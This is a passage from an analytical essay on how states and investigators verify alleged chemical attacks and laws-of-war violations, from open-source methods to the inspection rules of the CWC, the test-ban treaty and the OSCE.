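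The OSCE's governments received the full report on 7 September, and the public received the summary. Braverman credits the investigation with allowing the monitors to keep working and making private talks about mines possible. The first claim is plausible, since a finding of deliberate attack would have made patrols harder to justify. She offers no evidence that the talks took place.

### Good offices

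The OSCE could not have requested an ordinary inquiry under Article 90 because it was not a party to the conflict. Braverman adds that Russia had not accepted the commission's competence, but Russia's declaration accepting it was still in force in 2017. A state that had made such a declaration could have tried to request an inquiry. The commission instead used another part of its mandate, which allows it to offer its "good offices", or friendly help, to restore respect for the laws of war.

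Whether this is legal depends on how one reads a short article. Its consent requirements apply when the commission is to "enquire", but its passage on good offices uses the word "facilitate". Braverman therefore argues that good offices need no consent from the warring parties. But under the commission's own rules, good offices follow an inquiry, and the negotiators of the Protocol deliberately made inquiries hard to start. Schmadl thinks the parties' consent was still necessary.

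The commission's position is a stretch, since a team that examines wreckage and questions witnesses is plainly making an inquiry. But the commission did not force the inquiry on anyone. The agreement with the OSCE gave the team no right to enter territory, so Ukraine and the separatists who held the road must have at least tolerated its presence. The UN General Assembly has since noted the 2017 mission with approval, which makes a serious legal challenge less likely.

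The second mission followed an Israeli strike on an aid convoy in Gaza on 1 April 2024, which killed seven people working for World Central Kitchen. The commission offered its good offices to six governments, including those of several victims. Only Poland, which had lost a citizen, is known to have accepted. The Polish government's *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2025) records that the government received a confidential report on 18 October 2024.

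Israel had already admitted the strike and said that its forces had mistaken an aid worker for a gunman. The harder question was how its procedures had allowed this, and Israel held most of the relevant records. Israel has never accepted the commission's competence. Nobody outside the process can tell whether it cooperated, or how much the investigators learned without its help. The commission says that the Polish government approved of the report, but approval from the government that requested the investigation is weak evidence that it succeeded.

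### Public inquiries and criminal courts

By the time the commission had its twenty declarations, governments were losing interest in confidential inquiries. Garraway writes that the 1990s brought international criminal tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. These courts were set up to punish individuals, and a confidential report to the warring parties was of little use to them.

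UN bodies also began to set up many more commissions of inquiry. Braverman counts 79 inquiry mandates since 1963, including 36 from the Human Rights Council, which was created in 2006. Just five had the express consent of the state under investigation. The state can usually keep investigators out of its territory, but it can't stop them from interviewing refugees, studying satellite images and publishing what they find.

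These inquiries cover governments that the commission can't investigate without their consent. In September 2026, a UN mission on Iran reported crimes against humanity by the Iranian government and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes there, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). AFP's *UN probe accuses Israel of 'extermination' in West Bank* (2026) reports that another UN commission accused Israel the next month of the crime of extermination in the West Bank.

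Braverman sees a drawback in this approach. The three people who led the UN inquiry on Ukraine in 2022 were experts in human rights or criminal law, not the laws of war. They found that Russia had carried out indiscriminate attacks in the city of Chernihiv, without seeing the information its commanders had when they ordered the attacks. She expects armies to share such information more readily with a body that keeps its reports secret. That may be true, but there is no public evidence of it from either of the commission's missions, and most governments that received the commission's offers did not reply.

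### Proposals for reform

Switzerland and the ICRC proposed a new, stronger mechanism to improve compliance with the laws of war, but states could not agree on it in 2015. At an international Red Cross conference in 2019, states also dropped a proposed text encouraging governments to accept the existing commission. A separate pledge of support attracted 31 states and national bodies on humanitarian law.

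More declarations would help, particularly from countries likely to go to war with one another. But Russia and Ukraine had both made one, and no state used either declaration. In the ICRC's *The Independent Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2018), Cristina Azzarello and Matthieu Niederhauser suggest that the commission could look for cases itself. It could collect information on particular incidents and ask the governments involved for their consent. It could also offer its services to international organisations.

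In late 2025 the commission offered to help the UN whenever parties to a conflict attack peacekeepers. This is probably its best chance of getting regular work, because the UN would have a practical reason to find out what happened to its own people, as the OSCE did in 2017. But such inquiries would leave out most victims of war, who do not work for an international organisation that could request one on their behalf.

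## Evidence from open sources and civil society

Médecins Sans Frontières had no right to request an inquiry into the bombing of its hospital. The procedures for chemical and biological weapons don't let victims, charities or journalists start an investigation either. But these groups often have evidence that inspectors lack, because they reached the scene first or kept looking after governments had stopped.

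Some material from open sources and civil society serves only as a lead. In 2017, for example, OPCW staff used news reports to work out roughly where an attack near Lataminah had taken place and began to identify people to interview (OPCW, 2017). Other material becomes evidence itself, such as videos, satellite images, flight records or soil that a resident dug from a crater. Investigators then have to decide how far to trust something that a stranger filmed, collected or bought.

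### Checking a video

The usual standard for online material is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley. It covers investigations from the first search to the final analysis.

An investigator who finds a relevant image or video online first saves it, since the platform or the owner may delete it within hours. A proper capture includes the file, its web address, the surrounding page, and a note of who saved it and when. The investigator also computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash, so anyone can later check that the stored copy has not changed.

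Investigators next work out where and when someone filmed the video. They match minarets, hills and road junctions against satellite images, a method called geolocation. Shadows give a rough time of day, and weather records can rule out some dates. The upload time gives the latest time the video could have been filmed. Many platforms strip out the metadata, the hidden record of date, device and sometimes location, so investigators try to get the original file from the person who made it.

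Investigators also look for signs of manipulation and search for earlier copies, since old footage from another war is a common kind of fake. Then they look for independent support, such as a second video from a different angle, a hospital record or a witness. Reposts of the same clip do not count as independent support, however many accounts share it.

Finally, the investigator documents everyone who has handled the file. OHCHR warns that courts usually require proof of authenticity and a chain of custody, and that unsound collection can make material unreliable. Mehandru and Koenig point out in *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights* that journalists developed many of these methods while courts were becoming stricter about custody. A hash can reveal changes made after the investigator captures a file but not before, which is one reason why finding the person who filmed it is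 so valuable.

Even a genuine video may not show which chemical was used. A yellow-green cloud suggests chlorine, but sarin is colourless, and many irritants cause coughing and streaming eyes.

### Naming the suspects in Salisbury and Tomsk

In September 2018 British prosecutors charged two men over the Salisbury poisoning under the names in their passports, Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. Police thought the names were probably false. Within five weeks Bellingcat, an investigative group that works largely from online data, and The Insider, a Russian news site, identified the men as Alexander Mishkin and Anatoliy Chepiga, officers of Russian military intelligence.

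The journalists guessed that "Boshirov" had attended a military academy. They searched material about graduates until they found a possible name, then checked it against leaked address databases and an old passport file with a photograph. They assumed that "Petrov" had kept his real first name, patronymic and date of birth. A search of leaked databases produced the name Mishkin, and people from his home village recognised him.

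The European Union sanctioned both men under these names in January 2019, and British police confirmed the names in 2021, when they announced charges against a third suspect. The police had their own evidence, including camera footage and travel records, so the case did not depend on Bellingcat. No court has tested any of this evidence at trial because the suspects are in Russia and out of reach.

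The Navalny investigation relied much more on purchased data. In December 2020 Bellingcat, The Insider, Der Spiegel and CNN named members of a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, who had followed Navalny on dozens of trips since 2017. Some had been in or near Tomsk, the Siberian city where he stayed before he fell ill. The journalists had bought phone and flight records from brokers in Russia, where corrupt officials and employees sell such data cheaply. They looked for passengers who repeatedly flew to Navalny's destinations, and for calls between them around the time of the poisoning.

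The suspects' travel records are strong evidence that they had Navalny under surveillance, but the records can't show what the men did in Tomsk. President Vladimir Putin said that the security services ought to keep an eye on Navalny, but denied that they had poisoned him. A week after the records were published, Navalny released more direct evidence, a recording of a phone call in which he pretended to be a senior official's aide and one of the suspects talked about cleaning Navalny's underwear. The FSB called the recording a fake.

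Britain sanctioned seven FSB officers in August 2021 over the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, citing phone and travel records among its evidence. The OPCW did not use the records this way because its task in Berlin did not include identifying anyone. A criminal court would want to know how the brokers who sold the records got them and whether anyone had altered them. The phone companies' originals could show whether the records had been altered, but they were in Russia, which opened no criminal case. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had failed to investigate the poisoning effectively.

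### The archive of Syrian attacks

Syrians filmed so much of their war that the videos became hard to preserve. Activists founded the Syrian Archive in 2014 to save and verify them. In 2017, YouTube's automatic filters removed large numbers of Syrian videos, including some that documented attacks, as extremist material. In 2018, the archive published a database of more than 800 verified videos covering about 200 reported chemical attacks.

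OPCW investigators use large amounts of this kind of material. For the attack on Kafr Zeita, the Investigation and Identification Team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. Its witnesses included civilian spotters who watched for aircraft, a network that inspectors could not have set up after the attack. The Syrian Network for Human Rights says it was a primary source for all five of the team's reports (SNHR 2026).

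The team's Marea investigation shows how much work such files can require. Mustard shells hit the town on 21 August 2015 and again eleven days later, and both attacks struck one witness's house. To separate the two attacks, the team located every crater and shell it could find in videos and photographs, used hospital records to date each patient's exposure, and asked witnesses where the patients had first touched the liquid. It also hired two specialists in geolocation and open-source research, and a forensic institute to examine metadata. Some of the Islamic State's statements about chemical weapons were on the dark web, which the team searched from isolated virtual computers (OPCW 2024).

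The OPCW team used laboratory data from three samples that a third party had collected in Marea eight days after the attack, alongside results from the Fact-Finding Mission's samples. The 2013 UN mission had been stricter about samples with an uncertain history. The OPCW team's approach is reasonable when outside samples only add to a case that other evidence already supports.

Good videos are not enough without physical evidence. The Fact-Finding Mission examined a reported attack on Saraqib in August 2016 without being able to visit the site. The witnesses' accounts were consistent, and the patients' symptoms suggested an irritant. The mission checked the videos' metadata and location but could not establish whether anyone had used a chemical as a weapon (OPCW, 2020). The OPCW reached a much firmer conclusion about the attack on Kafr Zeita two months later because it had the gas cylinder.

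Courts have also begun to use civil society's work. The Syrian Archive and other groups joined survivors in filing a complaint in Paris about the Ghouta attack, and in 2023 French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad. France's highest court annulled the warrant in July 2025 because Assad had immunity as the sitting president when the judges issued it. The decision did not concern the quality of the evidence.

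### Chlorine barrels in Sudan

In 2025, the United States accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons and imposed sanctions, but published no evidence. The broadcaster France 24 published the first evidence on 9 October that year. It reported that the army had dropped chlorine barrels on the Garri military base on 5 September 2024 and on the nearby al-Jaili oil refinery eight days later. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the army's opponent in the civil war, held both sites.

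RSF fighters photographed green and yellow barrels at Garri. Dan Kaszeta, a chemical defence specialist, told France 24 that they were clearly chlorine cylinders, of a type used worldwide to treat water. Markings on one barrel matched a shipment from India to Port Sudan in August 2024, according to ADF Magazine's *Evidence Supports Claim That Sudan Army Used Chlorine Gas Against RSF* (2025). France 24's *How did chlorine imported to Sudan for water purification end up* (2025) identifies the importer as a Sudanese company with links to the army. Kimball's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* (2026) reports that the company had assured the Indian exporter that the chlorine was only for drinking water.

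France 24 also showed its material to five chemical weapons experts, who found it consistent with chlorine. Human Rights Watch checked the locations of the videos itself and reached the same result. Its *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) called for an OPCW investigation, including a challenge inspection, and asked the United States to publish its evidence.

The shipping record is probably the best evidence in this case. The RSF took the pictures and controlled the ground, so it had a motive and an opportunity to stage the scene. But it would have had to obtain a barrel that an army-linked company had imported only weeks earlier. That is possible in a war where both sides loot, but the need to obtain the barrel makes staging less likely. The journalists had no samples, and nobody has given the OPCW a barrel. If one survives, its valve and paint could undergo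 the same tests as the Kafr Zeita cylinder.

Former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi for a 32-page report that Euronews published in September 2026. Two of them, interviewed separately, described a military aircraft over the refinery, barrel-like objects and a strange smell, after which about 20 workers had trouble breathing. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) notes that the officials found the accounts credible but could not identify the substance or conclude that it was a chemical weapon. Records from the refinery's clinic would help, if they still exist.

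The same month, The Washington Post described documents that pointed to a stock of 290 chemical munitions. Middle Eastern security officials had supplied the documents, which matters because governments in the region have taken sides in this war. The specialists the newspaper consulted thought the material credible but said that only access to sites, witnesses and physical evidence could settle the question.

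Sudan denies that its army used chlorine gas. Its own inquiry found "no evidence" of chemical contamination in Khartoum state in 2025, according to News Central TV's *Sudan Army Used Chlorine Gas in Attacks*. This finding is weak evidence of innocence, because chlorine gas disperses quickly and the inquiry took place a year after the reported attacks.

At the OPCW, the allegations have led to questions but no investigation. Canada told the Council in October 2025 that Sudan had not satisfactorily answered the African states that had sought clarification. The director-general said in March 2026 that the Secretariat had not received "any sufficiently substantiated request for additional activities" (OPCW). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reported Sudan's statement in July that it was ready to cooperate. According to the Russian state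 agency Sputnik, the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said in November that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help, and she asked members to share what they knew.

News of the Kafr Zeita attack in Syria appeared on 2 October 2016, and the Fact-Finding Mission interviewed someone remotely the next day (OPCW (2022)). It could do so because it already had a mandate for Syria. Sudan has no such mission, so the OPCW needs a government to act on what journalists have found. This difference has little to do with the quality of the first reports.

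### Money, motives and risk

Requiring a government to make the request spares the OPCW from having to answer every campaign group and makes a state take responsibility for the accusation. But it also allows a well-documented case to wait indefinitely. Any member state could attach France 24's findings to a challenge request at any time.

Accused governments often attack the credibility of the people who collected the evidence. Bellingcat has received grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds, and Western governments paid for much of the work of the White Helmets, the Syrian rescuers who filmed many attacks. This funding is a fair reason to check their work carefully, but anyone can repeat a geolocation with a satellite image, so it is a poor reason to dismiss one. Purchased phone records deserve more suspicion because most readers would have to buy them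 to check them.

Buying data also rewards corruption and funds brokers who also sell to stalkers and criminals. Russian authorities have prosecuted officials suspected of leaking records to journalists. Bellingcat defends its purchases on the grounds that it resorts to this market when a state refuses to investigate its own agents. I find that persuasive for an attempted murder by a security service, but buying data would be a bad routine practice for an international organisation, whose members would hardly accept it bribing their officials.

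Selection bias is harder to fix. People film attacks where they have phones, an internet connection and a reason to publicise them, so a lack of videos does not show that no attack happened. Much of the footage from Syria came from opposition areas, while the mission investigating the reported attacks on Syrian soldiers in Hama had no photographs of the munitions. Investigators can reduce this bias, but not remove it, by seeking evidence from the other side.

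Witnesses bear the greatest risk. The OPCW's team uses information only with informed consent, and does not approach a potential witness if it has reasonable grounds to believe contact would endanger them. It therefore knowingly gives up some evidence. Journalists face the same problem with fewer resources, and a video can identify the person who filmed it by showing which window they filmed from.

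### Fakes made with AI

On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran. A video that seemed to show the explosion at the gate spread quickly, and several news organisations used it. In October 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concluded that the video was almost certainly AI-generated and that a network of fake accounts had helped spread it. The bombing was real, so confirming it would not have exposed the fake video. Geolocation might not have helped either, because a video generator can start from a genuine photograph of a place.

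Software that detects AI-generated video helps, but it tends to work less well on compressed, repeatedly copied clips and on the output of generators its developers never saw. WITNESS, an organisation that trains people to film abuses, published criteria in 2025 for judging how detection tools perform in such conditions. A detector's score can justify a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a state or rejecting a victim's video.

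Investigators rely more on evidence that a forger would find hard to coordinate: the original file, the person who made it, footage from other angles, and physical remains. In the OPCW investigation of the Kafr Zeita attack, the team could test the theory that videos were fabricated against the cylinder itself. The OPCW's working group on AI had finished a report by March 2026, though the director-general did not mention fabricated video when summarizing its topics.

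Old archives have become more useful now that AI can generate convincing video. If the Syrian Archive recorded a file's hash in 2018, the file predates those generators and is very unlikely to be synthetic, though it could still be staged or mislabelled.

Genuine recordings are now easier to deny. The FSB called Navalny's phone call a fake in 2020, when cloning a voice well enough for a long conversation was much harder than it is today. One response is to have the camera sign each file when it is recorded, so that later changes can be detected. Some phones and cameras now do this under a standard called C2PA, and the eyeWitness to Atrocities app has offered a similar service since 2015. But few people caught in an attack will have such a device, and many platforms remove the signature when they process an upload. Signed files can also carry details that help a government find the person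 who filmed, so the C2PA standard does not require users to include their names.

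## Who can start an inspection and who can stop it: rules compared

A government that wants to act on evidence like France 24's has to use a formal procedure, and other governments may be able to stop it before any inspector travels. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the procedure is easy to start and hard to stop. European governments, by contrast, inspected one another's armies dozens of times a year under rules with far weaker rights of access.

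### Nine members or thirty

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows any member that suspects a secret nuclear explosion to request an on-site inspection. The inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote for it within 96 hours, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO (2022). The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention instead uses a blocking rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it.

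As with a challenge inspection, the requesting and accused states can't vote. The table shows what each side needs if both states sit on the council.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Members who can vote | 39 of 41 | 49 of 51 |
| The requesting state needs | 9 members who vote against stopping it, abstain or stay away | 30 votes in favour |
| The accused state needs | 31 votes to stop it | 20 members who vote against it, abstain or stay away |

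An undecided member helps the requesting state under the first rule and the accused state under the second, and many governments prefer not to take sides. When the OPCW's Council voted in 2018 on Russia's proposal after the Salisbury poisoning, six members supported Russia, 15 opposed it and 17 abstained. If members had split the same way over a British request for a challenge inspection in Russia, Russia would have been 25 votes short of stopping it. If the inspection had instead needed approval by the same share of members as the test ban treaty requires, Britain would have needed about 25 votes and fallen ten short. The 2018 vote was on a different question, but abstention is common in such disputes, as in the Security Council's vote on the Ukrainian laboratories.

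Requiring a council to approve an inspection is easier to defend for nuclear tests than for chemical weapons. The test-ban treaty provides for a worldwide network of stations that detect seismic waves, radioactive particles and sounds in the air and sea. All members can see the data, and a request for an inspection must be based on these data, on technical information from a state's own sensors, or on both. Council members would therefore often have some evidence that did not come from the accusing state, whereas an undeclared chemical plant sends out no signal of this kind.

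A test-ban inspection is harder to start than a challenge inspection, but inspectors get much more time. They have 60 days, which the council can extend by up to 70 days, compared with 84 hours. The team must submit a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all council members, or 26, votes to end it. Abstaining therefore helps the inspection continue at that stage, although drilling or an extension needs 26 votes in favour.

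If the council rejects a request in the first vote as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requesting state for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or bar it from the council for a time.

No state has tested these rules, because the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several have not. Under a third arrangement, the International Atomic Energy Agency can itself request a special inspection. When North Korea refused one in 1993, the agency's board could only refer the matter to the Security Council.

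### Four inspectors and forty-eight hours

The European procedures began with a fear of surprise attack. In 1986 the 35 members of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to announce large military exercises in advance so that nobody would mistake one for an invasion. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference*, a substantive agreement looked possible only in late summer that year, when the Soviet Union signalled that it would accept on-site inspection. The agreement provided for inspections with "no right of refusal".

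The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) allowed a state that doubted another's compliance to ask to inspect a particular area. The requesting state had to give reasons, but a dispute about those reasons could not delay the inspection. The host had to reply within 24 hours and let the team into the country within 36 hours of the request. No council voted, and no international organisation took part. The inspecting state sent its own officers and then gave a copy of their report to every other participating state.

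Each inspection team had at most four members, who could spend 48 hours examining the area from the ground, the air or both. The host could keep them out of military installations, vehicles and aircraft. An inspection could show whether thousands of troops were on the move, but it would have been useless for finding a hidden laboratory.

A state did not have to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. The quota protected states from harassment, but members of a military alliance could use up each other's quotas with friendly inspections. A statement annexed to the document therefore records an understanding that states would not use their alliances to get around the system.

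### Ninety inspections a year

Governments carried these inspections over into the Vienna Document in 1990. The document also provides for evaluation visits, in which foreign officers check a military unit against the data its government has supplied. It was last updated in 2011 and covers the 57 states of the OSCE, the successor to the CSCE. The OSCE still gives the quota as three inspections a year.

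States carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year between 1992 and 2012, according to an encyclopedia article, *Vienna Document*. Each of the 57 states had to accept up to three inspections a year, for a maximum of 171, so states used more than half of the inspections available.

Inspections also continued during serious disputes. In April 2018, the month Britain and Russia argued at the OPCW over the Salisbury poisoning, a team from Russia and Belarus carried out an inspection in the United Kingdom. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019) includes a photograph of the team's briefing.

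The system had a harder test in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea. By the end of October, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification activities in Ukraine, and 11 states, including Ukraine itself, had taken part in five in Russia. Part of the gap reflects the quotas. Ukraine wanted foreign witnesses and invited more than it had to, while Russia had no reason to exceed its obligations. But unidentified armed men turned back a group of military representatives who tried to enter Crimea at Ukraine's invitation.

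Shakirov quotes the researcher Johan Engvall, who called the document a "fair-weather" tool that is too weak for a severe crisis. That seems right about Crimea, where the dispute was most serious, but it is a little too harsh a judgment of the rest of the system, since a state at odds with most of Europe was still letting foreign officers inspect its forces.

### Conventional forces, and Russia's refusals

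The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited the tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons of NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. Its members inspected each other's declared bases under quotas that rose with the number of units a country had. They could also request a challenge inspection of an area outside those bases. The host could refuse, but then had to give reasonable assurance that the area contained none of the limited weapons. The *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992) allowed a team to include inspectors from several members and restricted publication of what it learned.

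A challenge inspection under the CFE treaty was much easier to stop than one under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the inspected state could stop it alone. Inspectors also made regular visits under the CFE treaty. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended the treaty too.

The Vienna Document lost most of its value for monitoring Russia in early 2022. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) reports that during a military build-up near Ukraine in 2021, Russia refused to answer Ukraine's formal questions but accepted a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. In January 2022 Latvia asked to inspect a joint exercise by Russia and Belarus. Russia could hardly claim so early in the year that its inspection quota was used up, and it refused, citing Covid-19. The Bulletin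 of the Atomic Scientists quotes the Latvian defence ministry's reply that the pandemic had not stopped Russia's troop movements. Russia then stopped accepting inspections and evaluation visits, and invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

The 1986 rules made an exception for inspections prevented by force majeure but did not specify who should judge such a claim. Any inspection system needs such an exception, and a host that wants to refuse an inspection will probably invoke it first. Russia's refusal gave other governments some information, since it was turning away inspectors while gathering an army. But by then they had satellite images of that army, and the refusal carried no automatic penalty.

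Russia also withheld its military data for 2023. It argued that the data would reach the Czech Republic, which had suspended its own commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine, which had refused to take part in that year's exchange. Fifty states had supplied their data by February 2023 and four more did so late, so the exchange continued without Russia, the country most of the others wanted to watch. *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) quotes a Russian foreign ministry statement from March that the country "does not renounce" its obligations but would act according to how others behaved.

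### A request that accuses nobody

The European inspections had several features that the chemical challenge inspection lacks. Quotas limited how much trouble a request could cause. They also gave each government a reason to request inspections in quiet years, because unused quota did not carry over. The rights were reciprocal, so an officer who hosted a foreign team might lead one abroad a few months later. Inspections were also routine by the 1990s. The Stockholm rules formally required a doubt about compliance, but governments were carrying out 90 inspections a year, so another request was not much of an accusation.

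A challenge inspection has no such background. The OPCW's routine inspections don't provide one, because its own staff conduct them at declared sites. The first challenge request will be a public statement that one government thinks another is cheating. Every year without a request probably makes the first one look more hostile.

States may have tolerated frequent European inspections not only because they were routine but also because each one revealed little. A government that let four foreigners drive around a training area for two days risked very little, whereas a challenge inspection can bring dozens of specialists into a secret building. The quotas also had a drawback in a crisis, because a host that had accepted three inspections could lawfully refuse a fourth until January.

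### The Moscow Mechanism

Another OSCE procedure, the Moscow Mechanism, does involve an accusation, and states use it regularly. Under this mechanism, created in 1991, small teams of independent experts examine human rights problems. In the most serious cases, one state with the support of nine others can start an investigation of another "even without that country's consent" (DFWatch, *OSCE deploys rare ‘Moscow mechanism’ against Georgia*, 2026).

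*Human dimension mechanism*, published by the OSCE's human rights office (ODIHR), lists 17 uses of the mechanism up to January 2026. Estonia and Moldova used it early on to have their own laws examined, and Russia invoked it in 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. An eighteenth use followed on 14 May 2026, when 41 states asked for an inquiry into Russia's militarisation of Ukrainian children. Nine of the 18 uses came between 1992 and 2020, and nine have come since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Six of the recent nine concern the war, and the other three concern repression in Russia, Belarus and Georgia.

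The voting rule explains much of this increase. Most OSCE decisions need the consent of all 57 members, and Russia has used its veto to close the organisation's field missions in Ukraine. In *How the OSCE helps collect evidence of potential war crimes in Ukraine*, the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2023) describes the Mechanism as a way around this deadlock. Some of the Mechanism's recent subjects, such as the treatment of prisoners of war, would also suit the IHFFC, but Russia no longer accepts that commission's competence.

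The Moscow Mechanism is easy to start partly because it guarantees so little access. A mission to Serbia and Montenegro in 1993 failed because the government would not cooperate. Experts can now do more from outside a country, using testimony from witnesses who have fled and material that people send them. The 2026 inquiry invited submissions by email and had less than six weeks from the invocation to finish. ODIHR's *Ukraine appoints three experts following the invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism* (2026) reports that Ukraine chose the three experts from a standing list. Russia can easily object to this, although the inquiry's findings can still be sound.

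Accusing another state is also less risky in a large group. Between 38 and 45 states joined each of the requests concerning Russia and Ukraine since 2022, so Russia would find it hard to punish any one of them. An inquiry may not carry much stigma either. In January 2026, 23 states requested an inquiry into Georgia, and in May Georgia joined the 41 states asking for one about Russia.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Who can stop it | Record |
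|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, Chemical Weapons Convention | One member | 31 of 41 council members | Never used |
| On-site inspection, nuclear test ban | One member, with 30 of 51 council votes | Enough council members who withhold their votes | Treaty not in force |
| Inspection, Vienna Document | One state, within a yearly quota | Nobody on paper, the host in practice | About 90 a year from 1992 to 2012, none in Russia since early 2022 |
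| Challenge inspection, CFE treaty | One member, within a quota | The host | Russia suspended the treaty in 2007 |
| Moscow Mechanism | Ten states in the most serious cases | Nobody, though the host can deny entry | 18 uses by May 2026 |

Voting rules matter most when many governments are undecided or one of them has a veto. They can explain why Russia's complaint failed in the Security Council and why the Moscow Mechanism became popular, but not why no state has requested a challenge inspection. Governments are probably more willing to request an inspection when it is easy to start one, but they also consider what a request implies and what they will lose by making it.

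### Ninety-nine mechanisms in Uppsala

A database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre allows a broader comparison because it codes 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Several teams analysed the database during a two-day research event in April 2026.

The number of parties makes a large difference to who inspects. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* (2026) that the parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements. In multilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other in only 53 per cent of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspects in 26 per cent, and an existing outside organisation inspects in 21 per cent. One reason is that two states can manage mutual inspections more easily than 193 can.

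International institutions run nine of the 13 challenge procedures in the database, but only about a fifth of all the mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters in hostile situations. That is plausible, since an accused state can dismiss a report by its accuser's officers more easily than one by an international institution. But both institutions and challenge procedures are concentrated in multilateral treaties, so they may appear together simply because negotiators of large treaties tend to include both.

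Among the published summaries, Chennery and colleagues and *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) count 31 agreements, while *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) counts 33 for the same 99 mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also report that every clause in the database against interfering with a state's satellites and other national technical means comes from a two-party treaty. But the test-ban treaty, which is open to all states, has such a clause in Article IV, so either the database leaves it out or someone coded it wrongly.

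A larger problem for explaining how states use these mechanisms is that the database records only what treaties permit. A challenge procedure counts as one mechanism whether states invoke it every month or have never invoked it. Miars and colleagues combine six features of treaty texts, including how automatically an inspection begins, into a score of verification intensity. The Chemical Weapons Convention could score well on such a scale without any state having requested a challenge inspection.

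Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that some future inspections should start automatically when monitoring equipment detects an anomaly, so that no state has to make an accusation. This would make inspections much less politically difficult to start. Members would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an anomaly, and a suspected state could try to negotiate a threshold that it expected to stay below. A host state could also still refuse to admit inspectors, as Russia did in January 2022.

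## Why states leave the strongest procedures unused

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection, even though one needs no majority vote and members have accused each other of violations. In 2000 the United States said that Iran was still making chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of agent. Cuba accused the United States of violating the convention at its naval base at Guantanamo Bay. Neither accusation had led to a request by the time Tucker wrote about them in 2002. In 2018 Britain accused Russia over the Salisbury poisoning and a US-led coalition bombed Syria, but no member requested a challenge inspection in either case.

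### The American case against Sudan

The most recent case began on 16 January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration imposed sanctions on General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, Sudan's army chief and de facto head of state, alleging that his army had used chemical weapons. On 24 April the Trump administration formally determined, under a 1991 US law, that Sudan's government had used them in 2024. *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons*, by the State Department's spokesperson (Bruce, 2025), announced restrictions on US exports and government credit. Officials waived some of the sanctions the law required, including those on foreign assistance, calling the waiver "essential to the national security interests" of the United States, according to a Federal Register notice.

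Washington did not say where the attacks had taken place or which chemicals Sudan had used, according to Nairobi Law Monthly's *Sudan rejects US sanctions over alleged chemical weapons use*. Kimball reports Sudan's complaint that the United States should have raised the matter through the OPCW. Sudan's legal argument is weak, because the treaty only encourages members to seek clarification first and does not forbid national sanctions. But Sudan had a point, because a challenge request requires only a "concern", and a government sure enough to impose sanctions has more than that.

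In its March 2026 *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)*, the United States asked Sudan to work with the OPCW and to declare any production facilities and chemical munitions, which a challenge inspection could have looked for. *Additional Sanctions on Sudan*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that the 1991 law calls for a second round of sanctions unless the president certifies within three months that the accused state has met certain conditions. The State Department imposed that round on 23 June 2026. At the OPCW's Executive Council in July, the United States repeated that Sudan had used chemical weapons and added that it "remained in non-compliance in 2025", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*.

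### Secrets and locations

Tucker suspected that Washington did not request a challenge inspection in Iran because it wanted to avoid exposing its intelligence. A requesting state can keep its sources secret, but it must name a site, and that alone reveals to the accused government that someone has been watching the place.

Jonathan Greengarden, then a law student, argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that secrecy was a much smaller obstacle in Syria, because victims had posted thousands of videos and a requesting state could have built its case on public material. Those videos could help prove the attacks, but a challenge request must identify a place where chemical weapons are made or stored, and a video of a gas cylinder on a roof shows only where the weapon landed. Britain had a similar problem in 2018, because it could not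 determine from the Salisbury samples which Russian laboratory to name.

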